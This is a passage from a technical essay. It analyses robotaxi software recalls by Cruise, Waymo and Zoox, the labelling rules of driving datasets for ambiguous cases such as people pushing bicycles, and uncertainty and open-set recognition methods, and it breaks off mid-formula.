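The car's sensors had a clear view of the woman for more than half a minute, and the software correctly classified and tracked her as a pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. It dropped her track about a second after that collision, 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit her, and from then on recognised her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi's impact. The car then braked because it detected something in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible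 person.

So the car did not need to classify her to brake in an emergency, but it braked too late. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, although a human driver could not have reacted that quickly. Cruise nevertheless wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

The car's next move depended on how its software classified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the dragging describes a subsystem that detected collisions and chose a response based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. The front bumper had hit the woman first, but the software recorded a side impact. It estimated the point of impact from tracking data collected just before contact, when the car's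 own body was hiding much of her from its lidar.

Pulling over makes some sense after a side impact, because anyone the car has brushed against is probably beside it and a stationary robotaxi blocks traffic, which Cruise had already been heavily criticized for. But pulling over with a person underneath is about the worst thing the car could do. The robotaxi stood still for roughly a twentieth of a second and then drove off at up to 7.7 mph. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

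A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, and 3.8 seconds after impact the left front wheel was spinning. That wheel slip stopped the car at 8.8 seconds. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software had interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. Without that misdiagnosis, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

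A rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging. The wait could have been short, because remote staff had live video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. The recall covered 950 systems, and Cruise said the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

Even so, this collision probably did not fall between categories. Cruise's system distinguished frontal from side impacts, and most people who watched the whole collision would call it frontal, so the software chose the wrong class when the right one was available. A run-over is arguably different from both, since the woman was at first partly on the hood and ended up underneath the car. If Cruise had no class for a person under the car, the scheme had a gap, but Cruise's public account says the software confused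 a frontal impact with a side impact.

### Poles, gates and closed lanes

Five months after the towed pickup, on May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, gives four conditions that had to hold together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
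- The software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably rates how bad it would be to hit an object, so that the car need not swerve for a plastic bag. A wooden utility pole is a clear case on any such scale, and the software misjudged it, so the pole fails the test for an input that falls between categories. Koopman's blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

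The gates and chains are harder to judge. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions with such barriers, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. The collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes them to how the software detected the objects "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection", which could describe almost any failure. Failing to detect a thin chain is a sensing problem, but detecting a closed gate and treating it as part of the roadside may be a category problem, since a gate is a barrier when shut and part of the road's edge when open. We can't tell from the report which of these happened, or how often.

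Waymo's freeway recalls raise a similar difficulty. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, lists two causes joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

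A closed lane could be a changing case, because a row of cones turns it from a place for cars into a place for workers while its surface and markings stay the same. But if the cones are easy to see, most drivers will have no doubt that the lane is closed, and a car that misses them has misclassified a clear case. If the software recognised the closure but drove in to avoid something else, the fault was in its priorities. Waymo does not say which cause applied to which car.

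All the recalled cars had new software by the end of June, but Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, the company released an update so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

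Waymo filed another recall on the same day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Cruise's software, in the bus collision, relied for too long on something it could no longer detect. Waymo's software may have done the opposite, abandoning an instruction because the officer was out of view. The officer was not hard to classify in either event, and Waymo's cars had already responded to the signals correctly.

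Flooding is another case in which the software recognised the danger but responded too weakly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covering 3,791 vehicles, describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at a lower speed. Ignoring the flooding class would have made things worse, since the car would have had no reason to slow down.

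### Zoox's recalls

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a near miss that resembles the Cruise dragging. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped, empty Zoox car and fell beside it. The car began to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could stop detecting a person lying right next to it. The company recalled 270 vehicles.

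Zoox gives lost detection of the scooter rider as the cause and does not mention a wrong label, so by its account the failure was one of sensing. A rider who ends up lying on the road does change class in a scheme that separates riders from pedestrians. But the failure would count as category-crossing only if the software lost the rider because a person on the ground no longer resembled any class it could recognize. The report does not address this.

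Two other Zoox recalls more clearly did not involve inputs that fell between categories. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) also covered 270 vehicles, which Zoox recalled because the software made wrong predictions about ordinary vehicles that approached slowly from the side and stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covered 332 vehicles, which Zoox recalled because they had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections.

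Smoke is neither a solid obstacle nor clear air, and it has no obvious place in a scheme that classifies road users. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not "detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. This would be a clear example of an input that fits no category if the sensors registered the smoke but the software had no class for it. If the sensors did not register the smoke, the classification scheme made no difference.

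### How many recalls fit

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed 16 recalls of their driving software between the start of 2023 and November 2026. Cruise filed three, Waymo eight and Zoox five. The Waymo and Zoox figures match outside counts. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, and two more followed in November. *Zoox, Inc. Safety Recalls* lists five. The total of 16 excludes Tesla, Pony.ai and other operators.

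Three of the 16 recalls have not come up yet. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking with another road user close behind, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that drove on too early after stopping for school buses. Zoox's first recall, from March 2025, covers two issues that the company did not consider defects. A recall fits only if it meets all four conditions.

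| Recall | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: towed pickup | Probably fits | The pickup was both a truck and a trailer |
| Cruise: articulated bus | Does not fit | The software had the right class |
| Cruise: pedestrian dragging | Does not fit | The software had a frontal class but chose another |
| Cruise: unexpected braking | Does not fit | Sensing was imprecise, or the software misjudged a risk ahead |
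| Waymo: utility pole | Does not fit | The software misjudged a clear case |
| Waymo: flooded roads | Does not fit | The software recognised the danger but did too little |
| Waymo: manual traffic control | Does not fit | The car lost sight of an officer it had obeyed |
| Zoox: vehicle approaching from the side | Does not fit | The vehicle was ordinary and the prediction was wrong |
| Zoox: person lying beside the car | Does not fit | The software stopped detecting the person |
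| Zoox: crossing lane lines | Does not fit | The fault was in lane-keeping |
| Waymo: gates and chains | Unclear | Waymo does not separate detection from response |
| Waymo: school buses | Unclear | The cars stopped correctly but left too early |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | Unclear | Waymo gives two possible causes |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | Unclear | The same problem persisted after a software fix |
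| Zoox: first recall | Unclear | Zoox did not accept that its two issues were defects |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | Unclear | The software may not have detected the smoke |

One of the 16 recalls probably involved category-crossing, which is not enough to call it a recurring cause of robotaxi recalls. Seven would be enough, but the total reaches seven only if every recall that the companies did not fully explain involved the same kind of failure.

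The evidence better supports a related pattern, in which the car sensed the object, acted on a class or score, and would have done better to respond to the object's position and motion alone. Four of the 16 recalls fit this pattern: those for the bus, the pickup, the dragging and the pole. They come from two companies, and the Tempe crash adds a third. Only the pickup was clearly hard to fit into the category scheme, so adding more classes would not have prevented most of these failures.

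Counting recalls also gives very different problems equal weight. The recalls for gates and closed freeway lanes cover 40 incidents, while those for the bus, the pickup, the dragging and the pole cover five. If we counted incidents instead, the result would depend almost entirely on the cases whose causes are least clear.

### What the filings leave out

On all three forms that Waymo filed for the pickup, the pole and the gates, the entry for the cause of the defect is "NR", for "not reported". That field is the most likely to show whether the vehicle's response to an object depended on the object's class.

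Companies and regulators can also disagree about whether there is anything to report. Zoox's first recall covered 258 vehicles (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025) and followed a long discussion with NHTSA. Zoox argued that neither of the two issues was a defect, because both were unlikely and of low severity, and it filed only after NHTSA disagreed. Waymo filed its recall for gates and chains a year after NHTSA opened its investigation. A failure that regulators never notice may produce no public report.

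Cruise had to report the October 2023 crash to NHTSA within one day and again within ten. Neither report mentioned that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees knew it by the first morning. A paralegal filed both, and Luu notes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had approved a draft without it. If required reports can omit such a fact after a severe injury, reports of minor collisions are probably less careful.

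Some failures go unreported, so the true number of category-crossing failures is probably higher than the number in the recalls. Their share of all failures is not necessarily higher, because the failures that companies report may be unusually strange. Waymo's safety board decided to report the pickup collisions because of their "unique characteristics", and Cruise cited the "anomalous nature" of the bus collision. An ordinary misjudgement that caused the same minor damage might never have led to a recall. The filings also do not record how many awkwardly towed vehicles or half-hidden buses the cars passed safely.

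Events that the companies describe as rare could recur within months across a large fleet. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is many lifetimes of driving for one car. But if each of Waymo's 4,488 recalled cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 164 million miles a year, and a fault at Cruise's estimated rate would recur about 1.6 to 16 times a year.

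## How training labels and forced choices hide in-between cases

Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, and the NTSB did not identify why the classifier failed. Crash and recall reports describe cars already on the road, but a classifier learns its classes earlier, from examples that people have labelled. Training usually treats the annotator's label as right and every other class as wrong. If annotators must choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the network learns their choice, and the data doesn't record any doubt they had.

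### A person pushing a bicycle, in five datasets

Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities, has an explicit rule for cyclists who dismount. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) defines a "person" as someone who would mainly use their legs to move, including "people pushing a bicycle" and anyone who stands beside one without straddling it. A "rider" relies on a device to move, which can be a bicycle, a horse, a wheelchair or a convertible. A cyclist who gets off therefore becomes a person once both legs are on one side of the frame. Annotators label the image pixel by pixel, so the bicycle gets its own label.

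*SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset of labelled lidar scans, has a rule with the opposite effect. Its "bicyclist" class covers people riding a bicycle or "standing in close range to a bicycle (within arm reach)". The bicycle itself also gets the label "bicyclist", because a single scan has too few points to separate a rider from the vehicle. The "person" class covers humans "moving by their own legs", so someone pushing a bicycle arguably fits both definitions, but the arm's-reach rule is more specific.

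Those scans came from KITTI, an older dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in 2011. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, lists its classes as car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and "Misc". Each object gets one class and a three-dimensional box. The paper gives no rule for a pushed bicycle, and the list has no class for a bicycle without a rider.

The box labels in Waymo's public dataset have the same gap. *Waymo Open Dataset*, a documentation page for the driving-data software py123d, lists the labels as unknown, vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. Waymo also provides a finer set of 23 classes that separates pedestrians, bicyclists and bicycles.

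The nuScenes dataset records whether a bicycle has a rider as an attribute. Supervisely, which documents the format, explains that an attribute can change while the object's category stays the same. This works well when a cyclist gets off, because only the attribute has to change. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 7,331 annotations of cycles with a rider and 17,345 without.

| Dataset | What gets a label | Person pushing a bicycle | Bicycle on its own |
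|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Box | No rule in the paper | No class |
| Cityscapes | Pixel | Person, with the bicycle separate | Bicycle |
| SemanticKITTI | Lidar point | Probably bicyclist | Bicycle |
| nuScenes | Box | Presumably pedestrian, with the bicycle separate | Bicycle |
| Waymo (boxes) | Box | Pedestrian or cyclist; the list alone does not settle it | No class |

A network trained on Cityscapes would learn to label Herzberg a person, while one trained on *SemanticKITTI* would probably learn to label her a bicyclist. Each label would be correct under its dataset's rules. If Uber's annotators had followed the arm's-reach rule, the label "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the crash would have been correct, but the prediction that she would continue along the left lane would have been just as wrong, since a rule for naming an object doesn't determine how it will move.

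Among other datasets, *InfraParis* (2023) follows the Cityscapes rule closely, but LLVIP puts riders and pedestrians into a single "person" class, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets. The survey also found mistakes, including one in ECP, which does separate riders from pedestrians. An annotator had labelled a scooter rider as a pedestrian and left out the scooter. Combining several datasets to get more examples therefore brings in conflicting labels, unless someone first reconciles the rules.

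### What happens to the leftovers

Cityscapes has several residual classes. "Dynamic" covers movable objects such as trash bins, buggies, luggage and animals, and "ground" covers surfaces that are hard to classify, for example because they have a dual purpose. The designers treat these labels as void and exclude them from the evaluation. In their own experiments, void pixels had no effect on training.

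The dataset includes cases that cross its categories, such as buggies and animals, but training and scoring both skip those pixels. A network trained this way never learns "none of these" as an answer. It assigns the pixels to one of its 19 classes, and the benchmark does not penalise it for doing so.

Where a region mixes two ordinary classes, Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* tells annotators to give the whole region the class of whatever is in front. Under this rule, leaves and the sky showing between them are all "tree", and the road visible between a bicycle's spokes is part of the bicycle.

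*SemanticKITTI* keeps its residual vehicle class, "other-vehicle", in use, but the class mixes buses, trams, trains, caravans and trailers with vehicles that were unclear or had no class. Annotators hid points they had already labelled to avoid overwriting them by accident, and a fallback label let them hide doubtful points too. This made labelling easier, but a network cannot learn from such a class how an unclear vehicle differs from an ordinary bus.

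Researchers may simplify a dataset's labels again after annotation. *nuScenes* (2020) was annotated with 23 classes, but its detection task merges them into 10 and removes classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. *BikeScenes* (2025) labels bike paths as a separate class, but its experiments merge them into "road" because the models it compares use a labeling scheme without that class.

Training images often contain many more kinds of things than their labels name. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent eight months searching 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, strollers, Segways and people with crutches. They found 47 of these classes in the training images of KITTI, whose original annotators had used eight classes, and 75 in the training and validation images of Cityscapes.

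Such objects are still scarce in the data. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. Embacher and colleagues also chose the 90 classes to be as unambiguous as possible, and none is for a person pushing a bicycle, so the new labels help more with objects that had no class than with objects between two classes.

### What a single label removes

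ImageNet's standard classification set gives each picture one of 1,000 labels, even if the picture shows several things. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues had people reassess the validation images and accept every label that applied. Recent classifiers showed smaller gains on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress had probably come from learning which of several correct labels the original labelling procedure tended to favour.

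*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset that keeps the full spread of about 50 people's judgements on each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 30 out of 50 people chose "cat" and 20 chose "dog", the training label would be 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog. Networks trained on these spreads did better on images from other sources than networks trained on single labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images.

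The spread of labels doesn't show why people disagreed, though. Each person had to pick one class, so a 60–40 split between two kinds of animal could mean that the animal looks like both or that the picture is too blurry to make out. In a dataset with busier pictures, it could also mean that both animals are there.

Multi-label annotation can record that two things are present. *TAG* (2026) uses a prompt to identify which of the 19 Cityscapes classes appear in an image, with the instruction that a visible cyclist and bicycle count as both "rider" and "bicycle". The example answer gives "rider" a probability of 0.87 and "bicycle" 0.92. Each class is a separate yes-or-no question, so a high probability for one does not lower the other. But the labels apply to the whole image, so a street with a pedestrian on one side and a parked bicycle on the other would get the same two labels as a woman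 pushing a bicycle across the road.

### Different scores, identical probabilities

A classifier with a softmax output discards information again each time it runs, because its probabilities $p$ depend only on the gaps between the raw scores $z$. For any two classes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives an object scores of 2.0 for vehicle, 1.9 for bicycle and 1.0 for pedestrian. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 6.69 and 2.72, which add up to 16.79, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. Another object gets scores of 0.1, 0.0 and −0.9. Their exponentials are 1.11, 1.00 and 0.41, which add up to 2.51, and dividing each by that total gives the same probabilities.

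If the scores measure evidence, the first object strongly resembles two classes and the second does not resemble any class much. Separate yes-or-no outputs, which turn each score into $1/(1+e^{-z})$, would keep them apart:

| | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object: raw scores | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| First object: softmax | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| First object: yes-or-no outputs | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
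| Second object: raw scores | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Second object: softmax | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Second object: yes-or-no outputs | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Designers can't get this benefit by applying the yes-or-no formula to a network they trained with softmax. Adding the same number to all of that network's scores doesn't change its probabilities, so training gives a score of zero no fixed meaning. Designers have to train a separate yes-or-no output for each category, with labels that allow more than one "yes". If every training example has a single label, the network will learn to treat a bicycle as evidence against a person.

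Many systems then pass on only the top class. In the first example, later steps receive the label "vehicle" but not the 0.40 for bicycle or the 0.16 for pedestrian, even though a 16 percent chance of a person may well be reason for a car to slow down. If the vehicle and bicycle scores swap, the label becomes "bicycle", although each score has moved by only 0.1 and each probability by about 0.04.

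Small variations between camera frames or lidar scans can therefore make a label alternate. Suppose the vehicle and bicycle scores average 2.0 and 1.9 but vary independently from frame to frame, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so "bicycle" has the higher score in 24 percent of frames. Two successive frames get different labels about 36 percent of the time, or three to four times a second at ten frames a second. Real labels would probably change less often, because successive frames look alike and their errors tend to be similar.

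Flicker between classes does no harm by itself. It was dangerous in Uber's software because each change of class discarded the object's tracking history, so even one change a second would have kept the software from accumulating much history.

### Ambiguity and lack of training

A classifier may give no class a high probability for either of two different reasons. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) illustrate both in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* with a network that reads handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is itself ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. The network should also be uncertain about a picture of a shirt, because its training included nothing similar. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

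People who label a thousand more shapes between 1 and 7 will still disagree, so the uncertainty will remain. But the network can learn to recognise shirts if people add them to the training set with a separate label.

When an image shows a person pushing a bicycle, the kind of uncertainty a network has depends partly on the labelling rule. Under the Cityscapes rule the correct label is "person", so a network that is uncertain about a clear view mainly needs more examples. If annotators have no rule and half of them choose "cyclist", more examples will only show the same split. Writing a rule can therefore remove some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty, but it cannot help when the image is too dark to show what the person is doing.

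One way to separate the two kinds is to train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal. For an ensemble of networks, the entropy of their averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(p_k)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement between networks}}_{\text{lack of training}}.$$

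If two networks both give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is ambiguity. If one network instead gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the average is again 0.5 for each class and the total entropy is again 0.69. But each network's own entropy is now zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

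The second case also shows why a single network's entropy is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Either network's output alone would have had zero entropy, indicating complete certainty.

### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

An ensemble takes several times the computing power of one network, which is a drawback in a moving car. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a single network. Its best-known demonstration uses tiny images and old networks, but the design is still useful because it includes both ambiguous and unfamiliar images.

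Dirty-MNIST mixes ordinary handwritten digits with digits that have several plausible labels. Networks trained on it were tested on whether they could tell new digits, both clear and ambiguous, from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The results were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of clothes gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen digit. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

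Softmax entropy reached only about 0.84. It was high for the most ambiguous digits, as it should have been, but for clothes it ranged from low to high, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Any threshold that caught most of the clothes would also have caught many ambiguous digits.

Mukhoti and colleagues then added a measure called feature density. Before assigning a class, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. After training, the researchers fitted one bell-shaped distribution per class to the features of the training images. For a new image, they calculated how densely the training images clustered around its features. The two measures together sort inputs into three groups:

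- **Low density:** the input is unfamiliar, and its class probabilities mean little.
- **High density, high entropy:** the input is familiar but ambiguous.
- **High density, low entropy:** the input is familiar and clear.

How well density worked depended heavily on the network:

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
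| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.83 | 0.999 |

LeNet and VGG-16 suffered from feature collapse, meaning that they gave some clothes nearly the same features as digits. Once that happens, no measure computed from the features can separate them. To prevent it, the distance between two images' features has to stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2).$$

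The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in an input from moving its features too far. ResNet's shortcut connections between layers help maintain the lower bound. Spectral normalisation enforces the upper bound by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.

The same paper shows a risk of using entropy to decide which images to label next. The researchers started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five most uncertain images in a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network that chose images by softmax entropy never got much above 50 percent accuracy, while the one that chose by feature density reached 70 percent with 240 labels. A driving company that sends its annotators the highest-entropy scenes could likewise spend much of its budget on scenes that another label won't clarify.

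Pearce and colleagues partly defend softmax. They report that on standard benchmarks its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that deep networks keep only the features that distinguish their classes. Unfamiliar images usually activate those features weakly or in odd combinations, so the class scores are closer together.

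The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Standard benchmarks consist mostly of clear pictures, so high entropy there usually means that an image is unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues themselves got 0.94 from softmax entropy when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of house numbers. When the familiar images include ambiguous ones, as street scenes do, high entropy can mean either that an image is unfamiliar or that it is ambiguous.

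The near-perfect result with clothes did not carry over to harder tests. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar pictures chosen to fool classifiers, feature density scored 0.59 and 0.63 with two ResNet models. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) later compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that produced properly separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

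The digit experiment also benefited from a training set that deliberately included ambiguous examples with several plausible labels. A driving dataset may lack such examples. If it contains few people pushing bicycles, feature density may flag such a person as unfamiliar. If it contains many and the annotators label them all "person", the network should learn that the case is clear. It can learn that the case is ambiguous only if the labels record the annotators' disagreement, which they can't do if each object must have one agreed label.

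## Open-set recognition and what it misses

If the training labels never mark people pushing bicycles as ambiguous, a network can't learn that they are. Its outputs for such a person may still differ from its outputs for ordinary pedestrians, and a detector could use that difference to reject the input instead of accepting a confident label. Researchers in open-set recognition look for such detectors.

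Walter Scheirer and colleagues were the first to define open-set recognition formally. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) explains that an open-set classifier learns from examples of known classes, then receives inputs from both known and unknown classes. It has to classify the inputs from known classes and reject the rest. Older classifiers with a "reject option" also decline some inputs, but only when they can't choose confidently between known classes, and they still assume that one of those classes is correct. Out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field that uses many of the same methods, tests only whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

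### Open space risk

An ordinary classifier assigns classes even in regions where it has had no training examples. If it separates pedestrians from vehicles with a straight line, everything on one side of the line is a pedestrian, however far it lies from any pedestrian in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from the training data open space. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier gives an input $x$ a known class and $f(x) = 0$ where it rejects the input. The open space risk is then

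$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx},$$

where $O$ is the open space and $S$ is the whole space under consideration. It is the share of the positively labelled space that lies far from the training data.

Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement between 0 and 100, and the pedestrians in its training data fill the range from 40 to 60 without large gaps. Anything more than 5 units from a training example counts as open space. A classifier that labels everything above 40 "pedestrian" covers 60 units, and the 35 units from 65 to 100 are open space, so its risk is 35/60, or 0.58. One that accepts only the range from 40 to 60 has a risk of zero. Both classify every training pedestrian correctly, so training error gives no reason to prefer the second.

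Scheirer and colleagues therefore proposed minimising both quantities together:

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_\varepsilon(f),$$

where $R_\varepsilon$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The two can conflict. If one more training pedestrian lies alone at 90, a band from 40 to 90 classifies it correctly, but 20 of its 50 units are open space, for a risk of 0.4. The band from 40 to 60 keeps the risk at zero and gets that pedestrian wrong. The group's first method, the 1-vs-Set machine, added a second boundary parallel to the usual one, so that the classifier accepted a slab of space instead of everything on one side.

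The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in what space, and that choice matters a lot for in-between cases. A person pushing a bicycle would lie in the gap between pedestrians and cyclists under some measures, but well inside one of the two groups under others.

Scheirer and colleagues also defined the "openness" of a task. In the version that Geng and colleagues recommend, it is

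$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}},$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of classes in training and testing. Six training classes and ten test classes give an openness of 0.13, and identical lists give zero, which means a completely closed task. By this measure, a test made up entirely of people pushing bicycles would be completely closed if the training data had classes for people and bicycles. Openness counts new classes and ignores new combinations of old ones.

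### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied the idea to deep networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the final softmax step and measures distance between lists of raw class scores. Each class has a typical pattern of scores. A photo of a hammerhead shark, for example, also tends to raise the scores for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs.

OpenMax learns those patterns before deployment:

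1. For each class, it averages the score lists of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It measures how far each of those images lies from the average.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve turns any new distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

It then processes each new image as follows:

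1. It takes the classes with the highest scores, ten of them in the experiments.
2. It lowers each of those scores according to the outlier probability, with the largest adjustment for the top-ranked class.
3. It gives the total amount it has removed to a new class, "unknown".
4. It applies softmax to all the classes, including "unknown".
5. It rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

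Suppose an object scores 5 for vehicle, 3 for bicycle and 1 for pedestrian. Softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 87 percent. But the scores together are far from those of a typical vehicle, and the outlier probability is 0.8. If, for simplicity, OpenMax adjusts only the top class, it moves 4 of the 5 points for "vehicle" to "unknown". The new probabilities are 68 percent for unknown, 25 percent for bicycle and about 3 percent each for vehicle and pedestrian, so OpenMax rejects the object.

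Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes absent from training, and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with a threshold. It was less likely to reject images from an unknown class when that class closely resembled a known one, such as another kind of shark.

OpenMax's advantage over plain softmax did not last. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on the harder TinyImageNet, compared with 0.68 and 0.58 for softmax. A method that trained the classifier better and used only its highest raw score to detect unknown inputs reached 0.94 and 0.83.

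### Thresholds and distances

Most current detectors are simpler than OpenMax. They compute one number for each input and reject the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Three common choices use the raw scores $z_i$, which researchers call logits:

- Maximum softmax is the highest class probability.
- Maximum logit is the highest raw score.
- Energy combines all the raw scores into $E = -T \ln \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is a constant, often 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input.

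Shah (2026) points out in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* that energy preserves information about the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards. The first object below is a clear vehicle, added for comparison. The second and third are the pair from the earlier example, whose different scores gave identical softmax probabilities.

| | Scores for vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy ($T = 1$) |
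|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear vehicle | 2.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.79 | 2.0 | −2.24 |
| Resembles two classes | 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 | 0.44 | 2.0 | −2.82 |
| Resembles none | 0.1, 0.0, −0.9 | 0.44 | 0.1 | −0.92 |

Maximum softmax would flag the second and third objects equally, while maximum logit and energy would flag only the third. The object that resembles two classes even looks more familiar than the clear vehicle when measured by energy, because its second high score adds to the sum.

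Other detectors ignore the scores and measure distance between features. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the training examples vary in each direction. If $h$ holds the input's features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within classes, the squared distance to the nearest class is

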